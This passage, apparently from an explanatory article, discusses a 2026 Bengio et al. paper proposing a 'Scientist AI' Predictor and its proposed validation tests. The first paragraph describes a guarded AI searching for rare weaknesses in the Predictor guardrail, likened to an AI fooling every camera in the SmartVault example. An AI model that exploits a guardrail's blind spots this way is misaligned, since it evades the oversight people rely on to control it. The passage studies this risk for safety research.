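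The Predictor may be less reliable when developers use it as a guardrail on another AI. Bengio and colleagues prove that, if training converges on typical questions, the Predictor will rarely give a confident answer when the ideal answer is not confident. But an AI that searches for a way past the guardrail won't ask typical questions and may find the rare exceptions, as the SmartVault's AI might find a plan that fools every camera. Bengio said in his talk that developers would also have to design such agents not to exploit the guardrail's weaknesses.

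The 2026 paper reports no experiments with a trained Scientist AI. It sets requirements for converting text into the two kinds of statement but gives no finished method. Bengio and colleagues propose tests of their assumptions about meaning. One example is checking whether the Predictor gives the same probability to a statement and its translation. Another is checking whether it distinguishes "X" from "someone claimed X" on subjects where it has seen mostly claims. They also suggest adapting an existing language model to the new objective as a cheaper first test of whether the approach makes reasoning safer and more accurate.
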